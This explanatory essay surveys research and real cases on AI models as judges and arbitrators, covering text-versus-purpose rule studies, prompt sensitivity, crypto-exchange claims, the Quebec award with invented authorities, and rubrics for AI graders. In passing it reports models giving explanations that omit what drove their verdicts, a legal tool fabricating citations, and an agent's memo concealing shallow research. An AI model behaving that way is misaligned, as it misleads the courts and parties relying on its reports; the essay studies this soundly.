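Two studies tested whether language models follow the words of a rule or its purpose, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, found that wording and purpose both affected the verdicts of every model they tested. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, concluded that OpenAI's GPT-4o is "a formalist judge, not a human judge". Both studies tested GPT-4o, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement.

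### A restaurant that bans dogs

Nunes and colleagues adapted an experiment that Flanagan and others ran on people in 2023. It used four rules: no dogs in a restaurant, no vehicles in a park, no shoes indoors and no shooting wild animals. Each rule came with a purpose. The restaurant, for example, banned dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. Each rule also came with four cases, one for each combination of violating or not violating its text and its purpose.

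| | Defeats the purpose | Leaves the purpose intact |
|---|---|---|
| **Breaks the text** | Vicky brings her noisy dog | Louis, who has a disability, brings a well-behaved service dog |
| **Satisfies the text** | Paula brings a squawking parrot | Josh brings a friend to lunch |

Louis's dog is a hard case like summary B, and Paula's parrot is one like summary A.

The 2023 cases were online, so models could have learned them during training. Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote a matching new set. In their first experiment, they analysed ratings from 115 people and ran each of four models 240 times. Each person and each run rated 16 cases, either all old or all new, on a scale from 1 to 7 for how much they agreed that the character "broke the rule". The table shows how many points ratings rose, on average, when a case broke the rule's text or defeated its purpose.

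| | Old cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of text on people | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Effect of text on the four models | 3.1 to 4.2 | 2.6 to 3.5 |
| Effect of purpose on the four models | 1.7 to 2.6 | 2.4 to 3.2 |

Purpose therefore affected all four models' judgments, and its effect was larger in the cases they couldn't have seen before. People also gave the text less weight in the new cases. The researchers hadn't predicted this, and they take the matching shift as a sign that the models picked up a subtle difference between the two sets of cases. But the shift among people explained less than 0.1% of the variation in ratings.

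The new cases also closely resemble the old ones. A guide dog became a service dog, and a naughty monkey became a parrot. A model that was never trained on text about Louis could still have learned that restaurants usually admit service dogs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models didn't memorize answers to particular cases, but weaker evidence that they didn't rely on familiar exceptions.

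Nunes and colleagues ran a second experiment on four newer and cheaper models: Qwen 3, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They used four versions of the instructions and sometimes reversed the rating scale. Both the text of a rule and its purpose affected every model's ratings under every variation. The models' average ratings also correlated strongly with people's (median 0.91).

That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose people gave Vicky an average of 7, Louis 5, Paula 3 and Josh 1. A judge that looked only at the text would give them 7, 7, 1 and 1, and its ratings would still correlate with people's at 0.89. The effect of purpose is better evidence, because purpose wouldn't change a text-only judge's ratings.

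### One judge, asked 240 times

The models' answers varied less than people's, even though Nunes and colleagues had set each model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to match the human spread as closely as possible. In the first experiment, people's ratings of the same case had a standard deviation of 1.16 points, compared with 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.57 for GPT-4o. The gap was smaller for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B, and not statistically significant.

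A small spread in a model's ratings can hide real disagreement among people. If diners were divided about Louis, hundreds of runs of one model might still return nearly the same rating, and a court would be wrong to read that as consensus. Running a model 240 times is also like asking one judge the same questions 240 times, so the results reliably show how that model treats these four rules but reveal little about other rules.

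*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to 25 legal questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers were broadly in line with people's but more uniform, and they tended to favour governments and corporations. On a question about detaining immigrants, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of pairings.

Agreeing with the public can also make a model more formalist. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that models reproduced ordinary people's tendency to take contracts literally, even where legal doctrine is less strict. The models matched the direction of people's judgments but often over- or understated the size of an effect.

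### Time to think

People rely more on a rule's text when they have time to think. In the 2023 experiment, some participants had to say within four seconds whether a character broke the rule, while others had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Breaking the rule's text raised the share who saw a violation by 48 percentage points in the fast group and 66 in the slow group. Defeating its purpose raised that share by 39 points in the fast group and 24 in the slow group. One explanation is that the delay lets people suppress an immediate moral reaction.

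Nunes and colleagues gave models the same instructions about time but had them answer with a single number, so a model did the same amount of processing whether the prompt mentioned four seconds or 15. They reasoned that a model that understood rules well should ignore the instruction, while one that had memorized the human results might imitate them.

GPT-4o and Llama ignored it, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus did not. The table shows how often these two models said that a character had broken the rule.

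| Case | Model | Told to answer in 4 seconds | Told to reflect for 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks only the text | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54% | 70% |
| Breaks only the text | Claude 3 Opus | 89% | 98% |
| Defeats only the purpose | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46% | 49% |
| Defeats only the purpose | Claude 3 Opus | 18% | 24% |

Both models moved towards the text in cases like Louis's, as people do. In cases like Paula's, Gemini barely changed and Claude moved in the opposite direction from people.

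The table also shows that two models can both give weight to text and purpose and still decide hard cases very differently. Claude 3 Opus almost always ruled against people like Louis and seldom against people like Paula, so in hard cases it was close to a textualist. Gemini's rulings were much more evenly split, so Louis would have had a far better chance with it. Purpose nevertheless had a statistically significant effect on both models.

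The newer, cheaper models all responded to the time instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted in the same direction as people, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3, unlike people, gave purpose more weight when told to reflect. These effects often disappeared when the researchers reworded the instructions. Nunes and colleagues accept that memorization may explain some of them. The models may also have been playing the role of study participants, as the instructions told them they were, and a participant with four seconds to answer would feel rushed.

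The last experiment let GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open model gpt-oss-120B reason longer before answering. More reasoning made no detectable difference for three of the five. With Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of text fell from 79 percentage points at low effort to 69 at high effort. gpt-oss found fewer violations at medium and high effort than at low effort, and the size of the drop depended on the kind of case. The researchers describe both changes as a shift towards purpose, which is the opposite of how people shifted when they had longer to think.

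### A war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran repeated an earlier experiment on 31 US federal judges. Participants decided an appeal in a case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The researchers varied whether the description of the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

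The federal judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran then tried, without success, to make the model behave more like the judges. The technology site Tech.co reports that they introduced it to legal realism, the theory that emotional and social factors influence judges' decisions, asked it to think about justice beyond the law, and told it explicitly to treat sympathetic defendants differently.

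Posner and Saran suggest, in a passage quoted by the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton (2025), that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because people can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. They also argue that if GPT-4o decides like a student, and students are worse judges than professionals, GPT-4o must be a worse judge too. But students could be worse at running a trial or assessing a witness and still be right to ignore a defendant's likeability. The argument works only if responding to sympathy is part of what makes the professionals better judges.

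### A car accident between two states

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), excerpted in a Hacker News discussion, used a more technical dispute. It repeated an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), in which 61 federal judges each had 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied in a car accident case.

The method for choosing depended on where the judge's imaginary court sat:

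- In Wyoming, the judge had to follow a rule. The law of the place where the accident happened applies, so an accident in Kansas calls for Kansas law.
- In South Dakota, the judge had to apply a standard. The law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute applies, so the judge has to consider other connections too, such as where the parties live.

Klerman and Spamann found that judges followed the law about 77% of the time under the rule and less than half the time under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only two states to choose from, random guessing would have done slightly better than the judges did under the standard.

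GPT-5 followed the law in every case, under both the rule and the standard, and did significantly better than the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. Posner and Saran say models are progressing toward "error-free allegiance to formalism" but leave open whether this makes them better or worse judges.

They also warn that the decisions they count as errors may not be errors. A standard gives judges some discretion, so a judge who departed from the obvious reading may have had a reason. There is little evidence that the reason was sympathy, though, since Klerman and Spamann varied how sympathetic the two sides were and found no effect on the judges' decisions. Their finding also makes the result with 31 judges seem less reliable, because federal judges did respond to sympathy in that experiment.

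### Sympathy and purpose

A judge can ignore sympathy and still follow a law's purpose. Laws against war crimes exist to punish and deter atrocities, whether or not the perpetrator is likeable, so a purposivist could disregard the sympathetic description. In the same way, a restaurant owner who wanted a quiet dining room would object to Vicky's noisy dog even if Vicky were charming. Neither of Posner and Saran's experiments included a case in which following the law would defeat its purpose, so they don't show what GPT-4o or GPT-5 would do in that situation.

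The word "formalist" also fits the Wyoming court better than the South Dakota one. A judge can apply Wyoming's rule by finding where the accident happened, without knowing why the place matters, but has to decide which connections are significant to apply South Dakota's standard. GPT-5 gave the expected answer under South Dakota's standard too. It may have weighed the connections sensibly, or it may have learned how courts usually treat this type of accident.

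Another difference is that Nunes and colleagues told the models the purpose of every rule, while judges often have to work out a law's purpose for themselves. In the restaurant case, the reason for the ban came straight after the ban. The vignettes show that a model can use a purpose it is given, but not that it can work one out.

Instructions also affect how models decide. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded legal rules when told to decide by justice, while people balanced the two.

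This suggests that models are formalistic partly because of how they are asked. A model told to apply the law may treat fairness as outside its task, even if it would reach a fair result when asked for one. Katz and Zamir made their models somewhat less rigid by asking them to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would decide, though the models remained far more rigid than people. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents had little effect.

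Justice also differs from purpose. Paula's parrot defeats the purpose of the dog ban, but it might be unfair to penalize her for breaking a rule that mentions only dogs. Katz and Zamir's results therefore don't contradict the finding that models consider both text and purpose when deciding whether somebody broke a rule. But they give developers reason to expect that one line in the prompt could change which considerations a model takes into account.

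### Verdicts that change with the question

Even a judge that considers purpose is of little use if its verdict depends on how someone phrases the question. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models for this with 138 insurance disputes. In one dispute, based on the case in which Judge Newsom consulted language models, a contractor installs an in-ground trampoline and his insurance covers "landscaping". The researchers asked whether each claim was covered, and phrased the question in nine ways. Some changes were very small, such as replacing "yes or no" with "no or yes". In other versions, the model had to say whether it agreed or disagreed that the claim was covered, or that it was not covered.

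In only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute did the model give the same verdict under all nine phrasings. The largest Llama models were especially sensitive to negation. The share of claims they judged to be covered shifted by about 45 percentage points when they were asked whether they agreed that a claim was not covered, rather than that it was.

GPT-4 was much more consistent, giving the same verdict under at least seven of the nine phrasings in 125 of the 138 disputes. It also matched people best, but it agreed with the majority only 83% of the time, even after the researchers used the human answers to choose the most favourable cut-off for its scores. A program that always answered "covered" would have agreed 61% of the time.

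One of GPT-4's mistakes involved a sculptor who fills an upstairs bathtub with paint. The tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her insurance policy covers a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". Only 17% of people thought she was covered, presumably because paint isn't water, but GPT-4 strongly favoured covering her. The prompt asked it to consider how people understand "internal source", and a bathtub probably is one. GPT-4 may have judged whether the source was internal instead of whether the policy covered the damage.

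Purushothama and colleagues deliberately chose models with little training beyond predicting text, apart from GPT-4, and had them answer without reasoning first. Some were very small, and three gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when the question was phrased most simply. The results are therefore a poor guide to the models a court might use in late 2026. Two of the researchers later worked with Petersen on a 2026 study that found reasoning models more robust, although the models' answers could still differ from most people's.

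*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) replies to this kind of criticism that the legal concern is how often the verdict flips, not how much a model's scores move. It also points out that people can measure a model's uncertainty and decide when to trust it. For example, a court could ask a question in nine ways and send the dispute to a person unless the answers agreed. This would also make it harder for a party to keep rephrasing the question until it got the verdict it wanted.

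By that standard, the evidence from the dog ban is incomplete. Nunes and colleagues showed that text and purpose kept their average effects when the instructions changed, but individual verdicts could still have changed. Suppose a model rules against Louis in 60% of runs under one set of instructions and 40% under another. Purpose might affect its rulings about equally under both, but Louis would probably lose under the first and win under the second.

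### Recognizing a purposivist

A model's formalism is unlikely to come from ignorance of other ways to judge, given evidence from October 2026. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collected 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with a majority opinion and a dissent. Three law-trained annotators labelled the reasoning in every opinion on 14 questions, including whether it relied more on text or on purpose. Ten recent models then did the same.

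The question of text versus purpose was one of the five on which trained annotators agreed most. On those five, two annotators chose the same label 76–81% of the time, and models agreed with annotators 75–79% of the time. The models were therefore about as good as the annotators at recognizing purposive reasoning in someone else's opinion.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether models could use this knowledge. They asked each model to predict how a judge had answered the legal question in a case, given the facts, the question and a profile of the judge's views drawn from earlier opinions, but not the judge's name. The majority's author and the dissenter had reached opposite answers. Without a profile, the prompts for the two judges would be identical, so accuracy had to be exactly 50%. With a profile, accuracy averaged 61.7%, ranging from 51.5% for GPT-5.6-Luna to 71.2% for Gemini 3.7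 Flash.

The gain of 11.7 percentage points is real but modest, and the models' memory of the cases probably reduced it. Without profiles, models gave the majority's answer 91% of the time, which suggests that they remembered how the Court had ruled. With profiles, they predicted 83% of majority authors correctly but only 41% of dissenters. The profiles covered all 14 questions, including one close to party politics, but the gain was still about 10 points without that question. A profile that gave only the judge's position on text and purpose also helped.

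These models can recognize how a purposivist reasons and, to some extent, predict what a purposivist would decide. They may not decide that way themselves, just as a lawyer can accurately predict a judge's ruling and still think it is wrong.

### What a verdict can reveal

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that people who want to use models for legal interpretation have to close two gaps. The first is reliability, because a method isn't measuring anything dependable if a small change to the prompt changes its answer. The second, which they call the epistemic gap, is whether the method measures the right thing. For example, a survey of cereal buyers would be a bad way to find the temperature of the sun, however many people answered.

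They mainly argue against the idea that a persuasive opinion proves good reasoning. Human opinions earn trust partly because a judge had to work through the law to write them, whereas a model can produce the same kind of text without that work. Unlike Ebrahimi Afrouzi, they take no position on whether a machine could ever have the moral faculties that judging might require. They think judging is a social process that must meet certain standards of rationality, and that nobody has yet shown how models meet them.

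The dog ban experiment avoids part of this objection because it measured models by their ratings, not their prose. When Nunes and colleagues examined some of the models' written reasoning, it mostly discussed the rule's text, even for cases like Paula's, where only the purpose was at stake. Few of the explanations acknowledged the rule's purpose. The sample was small, but it suggests that a model's explanation can omit something that affects its verdicts.

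*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) changed the authorities in legal problems to see whether models' answers changed too, and found that models cite authorities their verdicts don't depend on. Posner made a similar point in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He said it isn't clear that a model's stated reasons motivate its decisions, and that models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, which may not reveal why judges decided as they did.

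Verdicts are therefore better evidence than explanations, provided researchers change the rule's purpose. Nunes and colleagues changed the animal and kept the purpose of the ban fixed, so a model could have passed without using the stated purpose if it knew that people welcome service dogs and dislike squawking parrots.

As with the lease summaries, a stricter test would keep the cases the same and change the purpose. If the restaurant banned dogs because its chef had a severe allergy to them, admitting Louis's well-behaved dog would defeat the rule's purpose, but admitting Paula's parrot would not, however loud it was. A model that used this purpose would become stricter with Louis and more lenient with Paula, while one that relied on familiar exceptions would still excuse Louis.

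Researchers could then remove the stated reason and leave only clues, such as a medical note in the kitchen or a pile of complaints about barking. A model that inferred the right purpose from each clue, and changed its verdicts to match, would know what the ban was for in the sense that matters to Louis. But this wouldn't show whether the model would keep to that purpose if told to apply the rule exactly as written.

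## What happens when AI decides real claims?

A model ruled against Louis, but he and his service dog are fictional. In a real claim, somebody actually loses something, often on incomplete evidence and under a contract the other side wrote. A few organizations now use AI on such claims, or have tested it on claims that people had already decided.

### Ninety-nine claims against a crypto exchange

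Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some of its customer disputes to Kleros, a company whose randomly selected crowdsourced jurors decide them. Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean (2026) had language models decide 99 of these claims again, using the rules the jurors had received. They describe the results in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*. All three have an interest in the subject because they hold positions at Kleros, which sells dispute resolution. Ast founded and runs the company, George directs its research, and Dean sits on its supervisory board.

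| Judge | Customer wins | Lemon wins |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

The two versions of Claude gave the same verdict on 88 of the 99 claims (88.9%), but a judge that always ruled for Lemon without reading anything would have agreed with Opus 4.7 on 85. Lemon's win rate rose from 86% under Opus 4.7 to 95% under its successor. Ten of the 14 customers who won under Opus 4.7 lost under the newer version, while only one customer who had lost now won. If the two versions were equally likely to favor Lemon and differed only by chance, a split that lopsided would occur about 1% of the time.

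The human jurors' verdicts were closer to Opus 4.7's than to ChatGPT's. This doesn't show that Opus 4.7 is the better judge, because the claims have no ground truth and the jurors may have been too generous.

### The charge on an unused card

One of the ten customers disputed a payment of about $60 on a Lemon card that had been dormant since 2022. The customer pointed out that Lemon had produced no authentication records linking the customer to the payment. Opus 4.7 found strong signs of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 also found Lemon's defence weak, but ruled for Lemon because the customer still had to prove the claim. It judged that a payment to a legitimate payment processor fitted a data breach at another company better than a failure by Lemon.

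The verdict depended on the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence doesn't settle a question. But Opus 4.7 also seems to have focused on whether the charge was fraudulent, and Opus 4.8 on whether Lemon was to blame for it. If thieves stole the card number from another company, the customer still didn't make the payment, but Lemon might not be to blame.

This could be a disagreement about wording. If the rules require customers to prove Lemon was at fault, Opus 4.8 followed the text and Opus 4.7 departed from it. Ast and colleagues don't quote the rules on this point, but they report that Opus 4.8 read ambiguous contract terms in the company's favour, which wording alone can't explain. Courts in many countries read an ambiguous term in a standard-form contract against the company that wrote it, partly because the company could have written it more clearly.

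The choice is easier to defend with some idea of what customer claims are for. If they exist to refund people for payments they didn't make, the burden of proof should probably fall on Lemon, because it holds the records and a customer can hardly prove that they didn't do something. If claims exist only to make Lemon answer for its own failures, Opus 4.8's verdict makes more sense. Lemon would otherwise pay for other companies' breaches, and some customers might dispute payments they had made.

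Each version may just have had a different default for cases the rules didn't cover, without reasoning about any of this. Researchers could test that explanation by adding a rule that Lemon must show that the customer authorized the payment. If both versions then ruled for the customer, they probably differed only in that default.

A company that knows how each model tends to rule could name the most favourable one in its contracts. Ast and colleagues therefore suggest disclosing the model and version, letting parties object to it, and using panels of several models, much as Kleros already does with people. A panel wouldn't have helped these customers much because, as with the AI juries discussed earlier, a majority vote doesn't correct a leaning that most members share. The two Claude versions agreed on four customer wins, and ChatGPT's three could have added at most three more, so a majority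 of the three judges would have ruled for customers in four to seven of the 99 claims.

### A draft award for a person to sign

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator for construction disputes leaves the verdict to a person. Both sides must agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page explains the steps:

1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The system summarizes them, and the parties correct the summaries.
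2. The system sets out the claims, the key issues and a timeline, and the parties comment.
3. A human arbitrator edits the summaries of the key issues. The system analyses each issue, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis.
4. The system drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues.

The parties never see the system's analysis of the issues or its draft award. Feiner reports in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that the system runs on OpenAI's models and draws on handbooks in which human arbitrators describe how they evaluate different parts of a case. The association's one-page overview, also called *AI Arbitrator* (2025), says the association trained the system on past construction awards. The system therefore relies on the judgment of people who decided earlier disputes about what matters in a case, much as Piacente wanted umpires to do. That should work best when a new dispute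 resembles the old ones.

The association says that in early results, cases finished 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Its page doesn't give the number of cases, and Quinn Emanuel reported that the system had not issued any awards as of March 2026. It would be more useful to know how often arbitrators change the draft verdict, but the association told Feiner only that an arbitrator who disagrees with the system is about as likely to disagree with another arbitrator.

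Some of the savings come from the arbitrator starting with summaries rather than the hundreds of pages of documents an ordinary case might involve. If a summary of a lease dispute left out the penalty for leaving early, the arbitrator might not notice. The party who needed that clause would have good reason to complain, so the parties' review provides some of the checking that an opponent provides in a debate. It offers less protection to a small builder who doesn't know which clause matters.

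In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) also launched a Resolution Simulator, which lets one party see how a system with the same reasoning might decide its case. This could persuade people with weak cases to settle. It could also let a party rewrite its argument until the simulator ruled in its favour, a slow, manual version of training against the judge. The human arbitrator would then have to notice what the rewriting had hidden.

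### An arbitrator without a person

Arbitrus goes further and automates the whole arbitration. The evidence for it comes from the people selling it, who claim in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) that it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. Kieffaber is the lawyer who imagined Judge.AI, and Gandall and McLaren built the product.

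The Arbitrus paper reports that, in a test on 100 hypothetical disputes, the system invented no material, gave no incomplete responses and cited two sources that didn't support its point. These measures don't show whether the right side won. Even a perfect score on 100 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The price comparison also depends on the dispute. For a claim under $75,000, the paper estimates that an efficient human arbitrator would cost $10,500, although it says Arbitrus could charge half that.

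Gandall and colleagues are openly formalist and think other formalists should want Arbitrus to decide every private contract dispute in the United States. Their argument is strongest when two companies have negotiated the contract's wording, because the judge then holds each side to terms it chose. It is weaker for someone like the Lemon customer, who presumably accepted terms the company wrote.

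Arbitrus also doesn't tell people in advance how it would rule, because its makers worry that doing so might count as partiality under American arbitration law. Judge.AI was so predictable because it offered this feature.

### Judgments that only look right

A human reviewer is useful only if they can spot a bad draft. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models, now old, were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a small Polish model called Bielik.

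The models were good at formal checks. On 101 earlier cases, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 98.6% of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the public body had notified the other contractors about an appeal. But in the written part of the exam, each model had to write a full judgment and score at least 50 out of 100 to pass. The official examiners marked the judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

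| Author of the judgment | Examiners' score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 |

The examiners gave all three judgments zero for their use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave each of them 28 points out of 30. GPT-4o was given the right answer and apparently failed to compare the judgments with it, so not understanding what the dispute was for is unlikely to explain its scores. The judgments were fluent enough that even the examiners at first thought they looked valid. On closer reading, the examiners found that GPT-4.1 had raised a legal problem that wasn't in the case.

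The exam involved only one case, and newer models are much better at legal analysis. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) cites a blind study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to those of other professors in about 75% of comparisons. But a polished answer can still rest on incomplete research. When Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5 to analyse 88,800 public comments on a change to environmental regulations, it wrote a useful memo in 18 minutes. They discovered only by inspecting its searches that it had retrieved just the top ten results for each one. A judge who read only the memo could easily have missed an objection that the searches never found.

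### An award with imaginary authorities

In April 2026, a Canadian court set aside an arbitrator's award because of his use of AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported ruling of its kind.

Osman, a care provider, claimed C$1,225,000 from a Montreal health authority for a period when Osman had beds available but received no payment. The contract allowed 90 days to give written notice of a disagreement, but Osman gave notice 1,002 days after the authority's final refusal. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late without considering whether Osman deserved the money.

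Jeanniot could easily count the days, but he also had to decide whether the deadline was valid, which was difficult because Quebec law doesn't let contracts change the three-year limit for bringing this kind of claim. He decided that a deadline for giving notice was a different kind of limit. To support this, he cited an article, three court decisions and an arbitration award, none of which existed.

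In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court set aside Jeanniot's award on the basis of the parties' agreement. They had chosen Jeanniot as arbitrator, so they were entitled to have him decide. The only authorities supporting Jeanniot's own reasoning were imaginary, and Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had probably delegated part of the decision. Sheehan didn't find that the result was wrong, and he noted that an appeal court had upheld a similar notice requirement. He explained that a court can't set aside an award for an ordinary legal error. Using AI isn't a ground for setting one aside either. The parties had to choose a new arbitrator.

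Sheehan also explained that judges often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. An arbitrator who asks a machine to write the reasons for a verdict loses that chance to catch a mistake.

Jeanniot gave *Global Arbitration Review* a different account, which Mayer Brown quotes. He said he had drafted the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he didn't check. If so, he made the decision and Sheehan inferred too much. But in that case the authorities played no part in his decision, even though the award presented them to Osman as part of its justification.

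The ruling leaves room for minor uses of AI, and it will be hard to apply when AI is used less carelessly. In *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, Simson (2026) asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without an obvious sign like invented cases. If Jeanniot's tool had cited real decisions, Osman might never have suspected anything.

One of the court's general worries fits language models poorly. The court describes computer programs as too rigid for decisions that require discretion, because their logic produces a predetermined result. The Lemon customers had nearly the opposite problem, because updating the model was enough to change who won.

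### What the loser is owed

The Quebec case shows that a losing party can be entitled to more than an acceptable verdict. People also want to be heard. Bridget McCormack, then the head of the American Arbitration Association, told Feiner that parties like being asked whether the AI arbitrator has understood them. In a 2022 experiment that Feiner describes, people thought a hearing before a human judge was fairer than one before an AI judge, but they preferred speaking to an AI judge over having no chance to speak.

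A judge can hear a party's argument and still not answer it. The Lemon customer's best argument was that Lemon had produced no authentication records. Telling the customer "You have not proved your claim" gives a reason but doesn't answer that argument, because the customer would reasonably ask why they had to prove something that only Lemon's records could show.

If the rules clearly put the burden on customers, a procedural judge can honestly reply that the rule says so and that someone else had the authority to write it. Schauer would consider that a good reason. A customer who thinks the rule is unfair still knows who is responsible for it.

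If the rules don't assign the burden, that reply is false, because the judge chose who carries it. An adequate answer would explain that choice, for example by saying that Lemon shouldn't have to pay for another company's data breach. That explanation is a claim about what the process is for. A procedural judge could produce the same explanation by imitating human decisions, but if it had no influence on the verdict, the customer would be in Osman's position. Even a convincing rebuttal wouldn't help the customer, because it would address a reason that hadn't decided the case.

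Arbitration Matters' *Québec* argues that parties could agree to have AI decide some or all of a dispute, and would then have very little ground for challenging the award in court. French law is stricter. According to Mayer Brown, it allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator. Consent to an AI decision also means more in a negotiated construction contract than in an app's terms of service.

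What the loser can reasonably expect also depends on the alternative. At $500 an hour, the rate Gandall and colleagues assume for a human arbitrator, about seven minutes of work would cost as much as the disputed card payment. For a claim that small, a quick AI verdict with a short, honest reason may be the best option available. A person could review the few claims that the rules don't settle, but the AI judge would have to flag them, and it can do that only if it detects that it is making a choice.

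## Does telling the judge the purpose make it judge better?

A judge might notice such choices more often if its instructions explained what the rules were for. This might take only a sentence or two, so it would be an easy improvement if it worked. Developers already give judges their standards in several ways, some of which explain the purpose more fully than others.

### Four ways to set the standard

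Suppose an AI judge has to choose between two of the earlier lease summaries. Summary A omits the penalty for leaving early, while summary B includes it but is ten words over the 200-word limit.

The shortest instruction is "Pick the better summary." It doesn't define "better", so the judge relies on what it learned about good summaries in training. It might choose B because it is complete or just because it is longer. To turn the verdict into a score, the developer can ask several times and use each summary's share of the votes, as in the DeepMind debate training.

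A rubric makes the standard explicit. Suppose this one gives three points for staying under 200 words, three for stating the rent, deposit and length of the lease, and two for mentioning every charge the tenant might face:

score = points earned / points available

A wins with 6/8 (0.75) to B's 5/8 (0.63). If the word limit were worth only one point, B would win 5/6 to 4/6. Whoever set the point values therefore decided this hard case in advance, perhaps without realizing it.

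The developer could tell the judge that the summary must be short so that the tenant reads all of it, and must mention every charge so that nobody signs a lease they can't afford. With yes-or-no scoring, these reasons don't change B's score, because its 210 words still exceed the 200-word limit. They could help with a vaguer question, such as whether a refundable key deposit is a charge. The reason for the word limit could affect B's score only if the judge were allowed to give partial credit. It might then give B 2.5 of the three points for length, which would raise B's score to 0.94.

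Finally, the developer could replace the list with a general statement of principles, such as "Prefer the summary that best helps the tenant decide, and respect the client's instructions." The judge would then give each summary one overall score, perhaps from one to five. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is a much longer, real example. It describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, and it plays a central part in Claude's training.

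| Standard | How it becomes a score | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | Share of votes | Either |
| Rubric | Points for each criterion met | A, with the original points |
| Rubric with reasons | Points, with or without partial credit | A without partial credit, B with it |
| General principles | One overall score | Probably B |

Partial credit may make a judge less reliable. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared AI judges with human graders on reports by AI research agents. On macro-F1, the measure used in the debate experiments, the judges scored 0.72 to 0.76 with yes-or-no grades, but only 0.53 to 0.57 when a third grade allowed partial credit. Some of that drop comes from simply adding a grade, since a judge that guessed among equally common grades would score about 0.50 with two grades and 0.33 with three. Still, a judge needs some freedom in scoring to act on a reason, and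 people may disagree with how it uses that freedom.

### Better criteria

Rubrics can bring a judge closer to expert opinion. In *iRULER* (2026), agreement with two writing tutors on essay scores was 0.88 for a rubric-based judge and 0.76 for a judge called Text-LLM, where 1 is perfect agreement. The tutors also agreed closely with each other, so the task had a fairly settled standard.

The rubric has to be good. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested a judge of code patches, which are changes meant to fix a program. The judge's chance-corrected agreement with people was only 0.38 with a draft rubric, but it improved greatly after experts corrected errors in the draft and removed unnecessary requirements. The experts had to know what the patch was supposed to fix to recognize which requirements were unnecessary. The judge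 didn't need that knowledge because the experts had used it to improve the rubric.

Making a rubric clearer without consulting people is less promising. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that this made AI judges agree more with one another but not with humans. The clearer wording may have led the judges to share a reading that people didn't have in mind. The paper describes an earlier study in which adding examples, adding context and asking about each criterion separately tended to help, while more complex rubrics did worse. A statement of purpose is a form of added context, but that finding doesn't show whether stating the purpose would help.

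Models also have trouble writing standards for themselves. In a preliminary experiment in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), judges barely improved when they used principles they had generated themselves, but improved significantly when they used a filtered set.

### Reward models that follow a stated principle

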